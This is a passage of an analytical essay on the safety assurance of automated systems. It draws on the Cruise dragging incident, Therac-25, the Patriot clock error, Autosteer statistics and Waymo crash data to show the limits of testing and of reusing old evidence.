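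Cruise applied similar reasoning to malfunctions. Under its five-level scale, the car would pull over to a safe location if it still could, and stop in its lane only if it had completely lost its main driving system. This makes sense when the main danger comes from other traffic, as at Rimrock, where Story died on a fast road after an earlier crash had blocked a lane. But a person under the car is in danger from the car itself, so any movement can be worse than staying in the lane. Whether a stopping place is safe depends on who is nearby and what has just happened, which the software may not be able to detect after a collision.

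The Cruise car contacted a remote assistance centre, and staff connected within five seconds, but the car had started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that waiting for the staff's confirmation would have prevented the dragging, as would a safety driver in the car.

Cruise had to ask what its software would do if someone were lying in front of the car or underneath it, which is a foreseeable result of hitting a pedestrian. The exact sequence, which some Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical", was unusual, but the company did not have to foresee that a pedestrian would be thrown into the car's path from the next lane.

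After the collision, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations, and estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars with the software drove 100 miles a day, a figure assumed here for illustration, the fleet would have one such collision every three and a half months to three years. Cruise could have used the same methods before release, although it is easier to search for a problem after an accident has revealed it. Koopman notes that it is not publicly known whether Cruise had identified the risk. Unless Cruise had tested such cases seriously and found no problem, it was more confident in the pull-over manoeuvre than its evidence justified.

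California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in November and reported that the updated version would have kept the car stationary. Like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash, this is evidence about only one known scenario. Koopman recommends assuming that the reports Cruise commissioned are as favourable to the company as possible.

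### What a developer would need to test

The important figure for a safety function is how often it fails when the main function has already failed. Ordinary driving provides few such cases. In the invented example, a thousand random encounters would include about one failure of the main function, and only about 10 would be in low sun. A developer therefore has to look for such cases deliberately, by driving into glare, fog and dust or by replaying recordings in which the main function overlooked something.

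Such tests must also measure how early the warning comes, because a simple count of detections would include alerts issued immediately before impact, too late to protect anyone. At 70 mph, a driver who takes two seconds to respond travels 63 metres before braking, and stopping at 7 m/s² takes another 70 metres. The warning therefore has to come at least 133 metres, or just over four seconds, before the obstacle.

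Engineers should separately test how the system behaves after a failure or collision. For a robotaxi, they could place dummies in front of, beside and underneath the car, block some sensors and add errors to the map. They could also give the post-collision function a false location for the victim and check whether camera images or wheel data override it. Under Koopman's proposed standard, the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be under the car, is unambiguous.

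Adding a different kind of sensor can help, since low sun does not blind radar. But more sensors do not guarantee that the safety function is independent of the main one. Uber's test car and the Cruise robotaxi each had several kinds of sensor, and both failed because of how their software handled the data. The developer has to trace everything the two functions share, including maps, tracking data and training examples. The same applies to monitors that check a system's assumptions while it runs.

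### The cost of false alarms

A more sensitive safety function will intervene more often when nothing is wrong. Uber suppressed emergency braking in Tempe partly for this reason, and Cruise had trouble with unnecessary braking too. In December 2022 NHTSA began investigating after three Cruise cars were hit from behind when they braked hard as another road user approached quickly from the rear. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covered 1,194 cars. Cruise maintained that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, but accepted that such braking could increase the risk of a rear-end collision.

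Even an accurate safety function can produce mostly false alarms, because real failures are rare. In the invented example, the safety function catches about 747 of the main function's 1,000 failures. If it also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 999,000 encounters, it produces 9,990 false alarms. With about 13 false alarms for every useful one, drivers would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

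This is a strong objection to braking hard on weak evidence, but a weaker one to gentler responses, such as slowing slightly as visibility worsens. It is weaker still against keeping a car stationary after a collision, because collisions are rare and the car has already stopped. A robotaxi that waits unnecessarily can still do harm, and San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work. But remote staff could connect to the Cruise car within seconds, so if nobody had been hurt, waiting for them to check would probably have blocked the lane only briefly.

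## Evidence carried over from an earlier version or a different use

Developers reuse software from older products, update it after release and use it in new places, and they want to count its past performance as evidence of safety. Engineers call this a "proven in use" argument. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, explain that the argument fails if the new operating conditions differ from the old ones in a way that affects safety.

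Evidence about a system applies only to the particular hardware, software and settings it was gathered on, and to one use. If any of these change, the old test reports may no longer apply, but they look as convincing as before. The assessment of MCAS went out of date in this way while Boeing was still developing the 737 MAX.

### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, sold from late 1982. It treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did, because a filter absorbed much of the radiation before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the equipment for each type of treatment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a massive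 overdose.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that in two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, software only made the hardware more convenient to use. The Therac-20 also had interlocks, which were independent circuits and mechanical devices that kept the beam off when something was wrong. AECL reused software from both machines in the Therac-25, relied on it for more of the safety functions and left out some of the interlocks.

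The reused software contained a timing error. Operators often typed "x" for X-rays out of habit and then corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the software did not register changes. If the operator made the correction within those eight seconds, the screen showed the corrected prescription and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

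The Therac-20 had the same error, but there it only blew fuses. After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that his Therac-20 sometimes shut down three times a week when new students were using it, then ran for months without trouble. The students' unusual corrections triggered the error, and the interlocks stopped the beam.

The Therac-20's safety record was therefore evidence about the software and interlocks together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software makes a dangerous error in one treatment in 10,000 and the interlocks miss one error in 10,000. A million treatments would produce about 100 errors but probably no overdoses. Without the interlocks, the same software would cause about 100 overdoses. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that people often don't report failures that a backup catches, so the backup can look unnecessary.

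### The probabilities in AECL's analysis

In March 1983 AECL analysed the Therac-25 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it and gives each a probability. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and the probability that it would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

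AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out programming errors, on the grounds that AECL had reduced them through extensive testing on a simulator and in use on radiotherapy machines. It considered only computer errors caused by faulty hardware, stray particles or electromagnetic noise. At best, its figures described how often a correct program would go wrong. If its figure of 4 × 10⁻⁹ was the chance of such an error per treatment, a million treatments would be expected to produce 0.004 errors. AECL installed 11 machines, and six patients received overdoses from them.

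| Date | Clinic | Estimated overdose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Survived with minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications five months later |
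| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April; already terminally ill |

Three patients died from the overdoses or their complications. The timing error explains the two overdoses at Tyler. The last overdose, at Yakima, had a different cause. The software checked the turntable's position only when a one-byte counter was not zero. A byte can hold only 0 to 255, so the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. The operator gave a command at exactly that moment. The causes of the first three overdoses are less certain.

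### How AECL dismissed the reports

After the Marietta overdose, the clinic's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it out. AECL's engineers replied three days later that this was impossible. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a faulty turntable switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It modified the switches and told hospitals that the new design was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). Yet it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause.

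The next overdose, at Yakima, left a patient with striped burns. The hospital's staff did not believe the machine was at fault, partly because of the claimed improvement. AECL wrote to them that no malfunction could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it already knew about the accident at Hamilton.

After the first Tyler overdose, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing and suggested an electrical problem. The clinic resumed treatment on 7 April 1986 and overdosed another patient four days later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the operator then reproduced the fault and found that it appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. AECL could not reproduce it at first because its engineer typed too slowly. An error like this could easily go unnoticed through thousands of hours of use if the operators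 were less practised.

AECL also had a chance to restore a hardware protection. In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable's position, and in November the Canadian regulator asked for one. AECL did not announce one until February 1987, after the sixth overdose.

Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. But the available evidence is enough to call the assurance overconfident. AECL replaced interlocks with software, excluded programming errors from its analysis without justification, and sold a machine whose programming errors contributed to deaths. Leveson and Turner draw a general lesson about reuse: "Safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used".

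### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A rounding error had kept the Patriot air-defence battery assigned to protect the nearby air base from firing at the missile. The error would have been harmless in the use Patriot was designed for.

The Army originally intended Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about 1,500 mph. Each battery was meant to run for only a few hours in one place before moving, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in place and ran for days, and their targets flew at about 3,750 mph.

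After its radar detected a missile, Patriot predicted where the missile would appear next and looked only in a small window there, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time, which an internal clock counted in whole tenths of a second. To get seconds, the software in effect multiplied the count by 0.1. Binary numbers cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third:

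0.1 = 0.0001100110011001100… in binary

The computer could store only 24 bits, so it cut the number short. GAO does not give the stored value, but cutting it after 23 binary places reproduces the published errors:

Stored value = 838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

Error per tenth of a second ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, which is 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million tenths of a second. The total error was:

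3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time. The first three columns of the table are GAO's figures. The last column is calculated from Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
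| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Patriot could not track a Scud once its tracking window had shifted by 50%. The distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, somewhat faster than the 3,750 mph GAO gives elsewhere. At the lower speed, the window would still shift about 575 metres after 100 hours, far too much to track the missile. For an aircraft flying at 1,500 mph after the battery had run for four hours, the same error would shift the window only about nine metres.

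The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their batteries, but American commanders had decided not to because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other users did not run Patriot for eight hours at a time. They still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. It reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because of delays in arranging wartime transport.

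The crews could restart the computer instead of waiting for new software. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. On 21 February, the Army warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not say how long was too long. Simple arithmetic would have given the answer, because if the gate shifts 20% in eight hours, it shifts 50% in 20 hours.

Assuming short running times was reasonable for a mobile battery in Europe. Continuing to rely on that assumption after 11 February was overconfident, because the Army had measurements showing that at least one user ran Patriot for longer and that it lost accuracy as a result. The clock error prevented the battery from tracking the Scud and trying to intercept it, although an attempt might still have failed.

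### Patriot in crowded airspace, 2003

By the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Army was using Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles, and it did this well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that Patriot had engaged all nine missiles threatening the areas it was defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so.

Patriot batteries also misclassified a British and an American aircraft as attacking missiles and shot them down, killing three crew members. Fox News reported that the incidents took place in March and April.

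Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when people may not have time to assess each target. But in Iraq, Patriot faced nine missiles amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If there were two million, two mistaken shootings would amount to one error per million observations. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 friendly observations would have a 99.9% chance of revealing no errors. Good results against missiles gave even less information about the risk to friendly aircraft.

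The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries were also poorly connected to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. The board could not establish the exact causes of the shootings because the records were often insufficient.

One recommendation was to give Patriot operators more control. This could prevent some mistaken shootings, but it would also slow the response to a mass attack and require operators who can judge targets themselves. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

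### Updates, new cities and absent drivers

The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict, and crews had to shut a battery down for at least an hour or two each time. A carmaker can now update millions of cars over the air, as Tesla did in its Autopilot recall. Koopman, Kane and Black argue that developers should not treat any software change as small without very rigorous analysis, because a single wrong character can cause a catastrophe. The effects of a change are even harder to isolate with machine learning, because retraining can alter a model's behaviour in situations the developer was not trying to change.

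Removing the driver is a change too, even if the software stays the same. A robotaxi's record with an employee on board is evidence about the software and the employee together, just as the Therac-20's record depended on its interlocks. The car may also depend on a driver. Its controllability ratings under ISO 26262 may assume, for example, that someone will press harder on the brake pedal when power assistance fails. A company that turns the car into a robotaxi has to find these assumptions and make its software do what the driver would have done, but Koopman, Kane and Black note that the company may not have access to the original analysis.

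Expanding an automated driving system to a new city changes its use. A UN forum approved the first global rules for these systems in June 2026. Proposed guidance for applying the rules covers such expansions. According to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, a developer might not need to change the operational design domain if the new area falls within it and the developer has considered the conditions there. If traffic laws or behaviour differ from those the system has shown it can handle, the developer must amend the safety case.

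GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes an earlier proposal that would also have the developer consider traffic density and the types of moving object. A city with trams could then require new evidence even if its roads and speed limits were familiar. This approach is sensible, but it works only for differences that someone thinks to compare. The Army knew that Scuds flew faster than aircraft, but it learned only from the Israeli data how much running time mattered.

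### What developers have to show again

The UN rules require continuous monitoring and reporting, and an audited safety management system that covers the automated driving system's whole life, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that the rules rely more on these processes and the safety case than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. In practice, a developer will largely have to argue which evidence is still valid after a change, and the approval authority will have to judge that argument. The regulation for approving vehicles was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and they have six months to object.

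The revised form of a separate UN regulation on software updates makes a software identification number mandatory for updates to cars already on the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The number helps an authority check which version it approved, but it does not show whether the old tests still apply. Such a record would have been useful to AECL, whose quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines.

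The European Union requires manufacturers to document that a fully automated vehicle's driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It has proposed chapters on safety cases and on improvements after release, and is accepting comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

In 1986, the FDA insisted that AECL test rigorously after every modification. When AECL submitted test results for its correction of the Tyler error, an FDA reviewer noticed that the data appeared to show the correction did not work. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and it repeated the test.

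The main objection to repeating every test is that it would delay improvements that save lives. Even a short delay can be deadly, as it was at Dhahran. An AECL manager also said the last Therac-25 overdose would not have happened if the changes planned after the Tyler accidents had been installed. Expensive testing can also discourage developers from simplifying a design. The Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight in 1996, reused a navigation system from Ariane 4. Its developers left in a function the new rocket did not need to avoid requalifying the system, and Koopman, Kane and Black list this as a contributing factor in the failure.

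Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what the testing might find. Suppose, with invented figures, that an update would prevent one death a month and that repeating every test would take three months. The delay would lead to three deaths that the update would have prevented. If there is a 10% chance that the update contains a new fault that only these tests would catch, the delay saves lives on average only if that fault would kill more than 30 people before anyone stopped it.

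GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN guidelines on new approvals recommend avoiding duplicate tests where possible. Doing so is reasonable if the developer can show which claims a change affects and repeats the tests behind them. It is much riskier if nobody understands the fault, as when AECL modified the switches after the Hamilton accident.

A temporary restriction can reduce the danger while testing continues, if users know what to do and why. Patriot crews needed to be told to restart the system every few hours. After the Tyler overdoses, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the "up" key and tape over its contacts, so that operators could not use it to edit prescriptions. The FDA rejected the letter because it did not describe the defect or the danger to patients, and made AECL write to its customers again.

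## What accident-free testing can show

When a change makes old evidence unreliable, a developer can run the new version and count its failures. The count means little without the exposure, the amount of use it covers in miles, hours or flights. The count of fatal crashes is usually zero because few test fleets drive far enough for one to be likely. A short formula gives the fatal crash rates that a record with no fatal crashes rules out.

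### The bound for zero events

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant rate of λ per mile, and each crash is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without one is:

P(no fatal crash) = e^(−λn)

If the rate were high, a clean record would take a lot of luck. A tester who wants confidence C finds the rate at which the chance of a clean record is only 1 − C, and rejects every higher rate:

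e^(−λn) = 1 − C, so λ = −ln(1 − C) / n

At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the rate is −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied this to American roads in *Driving to Safety*. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to match that rate is:

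n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. That distance changes as human drivers get safer or more dangerous. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* (2026) gives the latest.

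| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| First half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |

Even a fleet that is safer than human drivers would often fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death, and a fleet with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74% chance.

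Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles before the Tempe crash. If the figure was 3 million, their record without a death ruled out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 100 deaths per 100 million miles, about 90 times the human rate. Average human drivers would have had a 97% chance of covering that distance without a death, and drivers 10 times as dangerous would have had a 72% chance. With Herzberg's death included, the 95% confidence interval is still wide, from 0.8 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles.

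### Rates too low to test

The problem is far worse for airliners, where the guideline for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. By the same formula, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft about 342,000 years, or 1,000 aircraft about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing can show that such software meets its reliability target. They also rejected the idea of reaching the target by having separately written versions of a program check one another. The reliability calculation for that approach assumes that the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take the same infeasible amount of testing.

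In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from another direction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, the chance of surviving another t hours is:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

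After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 99,000 is 1%. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as experience with similar products and the quality of the development process, and found that none of it could justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Airliners may still meet that rate, but nobody could have established this before they flew.

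Developers of automated cars have hoped to reduce the distance they must drive in tests by testing redundant parts separately. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated how large the reduction could be. They put the fatal accident rate of human drivers in Germany at roughly one per 250 million kilometres. Suppose the perception software is allowed to cause fatal accidents at no more than one-twentieth of that rate. Testing the whole system would then take 15 billion kilometres without a fatal accident. If the system has two neural networks and fails only when both are wrong, each network can be far less reliable, and about 260,000 kilometres of testing for each would be enough.

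The saving depends on the two networks making independent errors. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on simple image-recognition tasks and measured how strongly their errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always err together. Even the most different networks scored close to 0.6. If each network gets 1% of images wrong, the chance that both are wrong about the same image is:

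0.01² + 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.6%

If their errors were independent, the networks would both be wrong 0.01% of the time, about 60 times less often than they actually were. Training the networks to make different errors removed the correlation but made each network worse. Giving them data from different simulated sensors helped more, but not enough to achieve the promised saving. The tasks were much simpler than driving, so the correlation on a real road could be higher or lower, and a developer would have to measure it.

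Testing the perception software as a whole is no easier, because somebody has to label what is in each image before a tester can check the software's output. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling enough images would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

### Combining tests with prior confidence

Littlewood and Strigini's tester started with no opinion, but engineers who have analysed a design carefully have some reason to trust it. With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor can take this into account without assuming too much. The assessor states a probability that the system has no faults, in which case it will never fail. Nobody knows how often it would fail if it does have faults, so the assessor uses whichever failure rate gives the most pessimistic prediction. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that this worst case can be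 found, as Rushby explains.

Take an aircraft that its assessors are 90% sure is free of faults. It has made 1,000 test flights without a failure, and they want to know the chance that the next 9,000 will also go well. The worst case turns out to be a fault that causes a failure about once in 3,800 flights, rare enough to escape the tests but common enough to matter afterwards. The calculation has three steps:

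1. An aircraft with such a fault would pass all 1,000 tests 77% of the time. Passing them therefore lowers the probability of a fault only from 10% to 7.9%.
2. If the fault is there, the chance of at least one failure in the next 9,000 flights is 91%.
3. The overall chance of a failure is at most 7.9% × 91%, or 7.1%, so the chance of none is at least 92.9%.

The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of flights and for assessors who are only 50% sure. The second column uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula, with flights instead of hours.

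| Further flights after 1,000 clean ones | Chance of no failure, with no prior opinion | At least, if 50% sure of no faults | At least, if 90% sure of no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 9,000 | 10% | 60.3% | 92.9% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 50.0% | 90.0% |

An airliner type may make 100 million flights or more during its service life. Over that many flights, the 1,000 tests add almost nothing to the guaranteed chance of success, which is just the assessors' original belief. Rushby responds that initial approval needs to cover only a small fleet for a few months, and that those flights then supply evidence for the next period.

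This method has a serious limitation for automated cars, because nobody can expect learned perception to be free of faults. If the probability of having no faults is zero, the worst case is that the system is certain to fail eventually, and the method guarantees nothing. Rushby mentions a variant that allows faults if their chance of causing a failure is minuscule, but an assessor would still have to justify believing that the chance is so small, which the tests could not show.

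### What the calculations assume

All of these calculations assume more than the formulas show. The last assumption matters only when the tester compares the result with human drivers.

| Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| The test conditions are representative of later use | New cities, bad weather, higher speeds, or test routes chosen because they are easy |
| The system and the way people use it stay the same | Software updates, retraining, removing the safety driver, or relaxing a procedure |
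| The count includes every failure and the correct exposure | Unreported crashes, or missing mileage |
| The human comparison is fair | Different roads, different definitions of a crash, or mismatched units |

Changes in use can be hard to notice. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes "practical drift", in which operators gradually give up safety margins to improve performance. In its example, an aircraft uses a neural network to help steer itself along the runway's centreline. Its operators might let it stray further from the line before a backup takes over, so that it clears the runway faster. If nothing goes wrong for months, the change looks safe. The zero-event bound would keep falling as flights accumulated, even though the risk had risen.

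Comparing crash rates in mismatched units can easily produce a twofold error. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides with a human driver after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them. An analyst who compared its rate with one crash per 200 miles would wrongly conclude that it was twice as dangerous. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses this example to explain why it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes.

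### The 40 percent figure for Autosteer

Missing mileage data once made Tesla's driver assistance look much safer than the available data justified. In January 2017 NHTSA closed its investigation of the Williston crash without ordering a recall. It reported that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had fallen by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function. Using data from Tesla, NHTSA had calculated that there were 1.3 crashes in which an airbag deployed per million miles before installation and 0.8 afterwards.

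The figure was influential because it came from the regulator. Tesla cited it in March 2018, a week after the Mountain View crash. That May, NHTSA said it had not assessed how effective Autosteer was and described its calculation as a cursory comparison.

Quality Control Systems, a small American statistics firm, had to sue the government to get the underlying data. It published its reanalysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, in February 2019. The data covered 43,781 cars, but most were missing some of the mileage from around the time Autosteer was installed. NHTSA had counted crashes from cars whose miles before installation were partly or entirely missing from the total.

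For example, suppose a group of cars drives 10 million miles before Autosteer is installed and 10 million afterwards, with 10 crashes in each period. The true rate is one crash per million miles in both periods. If 4 million of the earlier miles are missing from the data but all the crashes are recorded, the earlier rate appears to be 10 / 6, or 1.67 per million. Autosteer then appears to have cut the crash rate by 40%, even though the true rate did not change.

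Only 5,714 cars had complete mileage for both periods. Among these, Quality Control Systems found that the rate rose 59% after installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 airbag crashes per million miles. Tesla objected that the firm had discarded the data from all but a small share of the cars. That is a fair reason not to treat the 59% as a measure of Autosteer's effect, since cars with complete records may have differed from the rest. But it does not make the 40% figure valid, because the discarded records lacked the miles needed to calculate a rate.

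Complete mileage data would still not have settled whether Autosteer reduced crashes, because NHTSA compared cars before and after Autosteer was installed without knowing whether it was on when they crashed. The missing mileage was a simpler problem that NHTSA could have found before publication by checking how many cars had gaps in their mileage.

### Waymo's record without a driver

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which makes its record the best statistical evidence so far for an automated driving system. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

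The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The 95% intervals are based on those counts and account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for errors in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
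| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The size of the benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and nine with cyclists instead of 65. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the expected number, and the 88 that occurred made up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's cars had nine head-on collisions that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

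Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, Austin and Los Angeles, where it had none. Some of these results are weak evidence because the cars had driven too few miles. In Atlanta, they had driven only 8.6 million miles, so the zero-event bound is 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles without such a crash give a bound of 0.04, well below the human rate of 0.15.

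Waymo's methods have been peer reviewed, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. The paper covers 56.7 million miles and reports 91% fewer airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% interval of 76% to 98%. None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase.

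Those researchers worked largely for Waymo, so an outside check is valuable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the rates of police-reportable crashes at 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

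IIHS had to judge which of the companies' many minor incidents a person would have reported. It counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars, compared with about 203 expected at the human rate. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if IIHS had missed more than two-thirds of the relevant crashes.

### How far the record can be stretched

Human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, so Waymo adjusts its estimate of the human injury-crash rate upward. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the serious-injury count if it cannot get the police report in time. The table includes only three serious-injury crashes, so adding a few would noticeably change the result. If the true number were six, the reduction in serious-injury crashes would be 90%.

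Another objection is that average drivers are a low standard, because they include drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because it has no mileage figures for them. But it cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars, over 25 million miles, had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The reduction was almost the same when compared with human-driven cars of all ages.

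These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured people much less often per mile than average drivers on the streets where they operate. They provide little evidence about safety on motorways, which Waymo leaves out of its analysis because it has driven few miles there, or in snow, which is rare in the five areas. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The results also can't be applied to other robotaxi companies, which must report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS could not calculate rates for them.

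The record also combines many software versions, so its average may not describe the latest release. Splitting it by version would leave too few crashes in each part for firm conclusions. Waymo accepts this limitation and uses its safety case, not the crash totals, to decide whether a release is ready. A good average can also hide a specific fault, like the one that led Waymo to recall its software after its cars passed stopped school buses.

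### Whether the miles settle deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough to get a statistically significant result. At the national rate for 2025, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If no one had died, the zero-event upper bound on Waymo's fatality rate would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, equal to the national rate.

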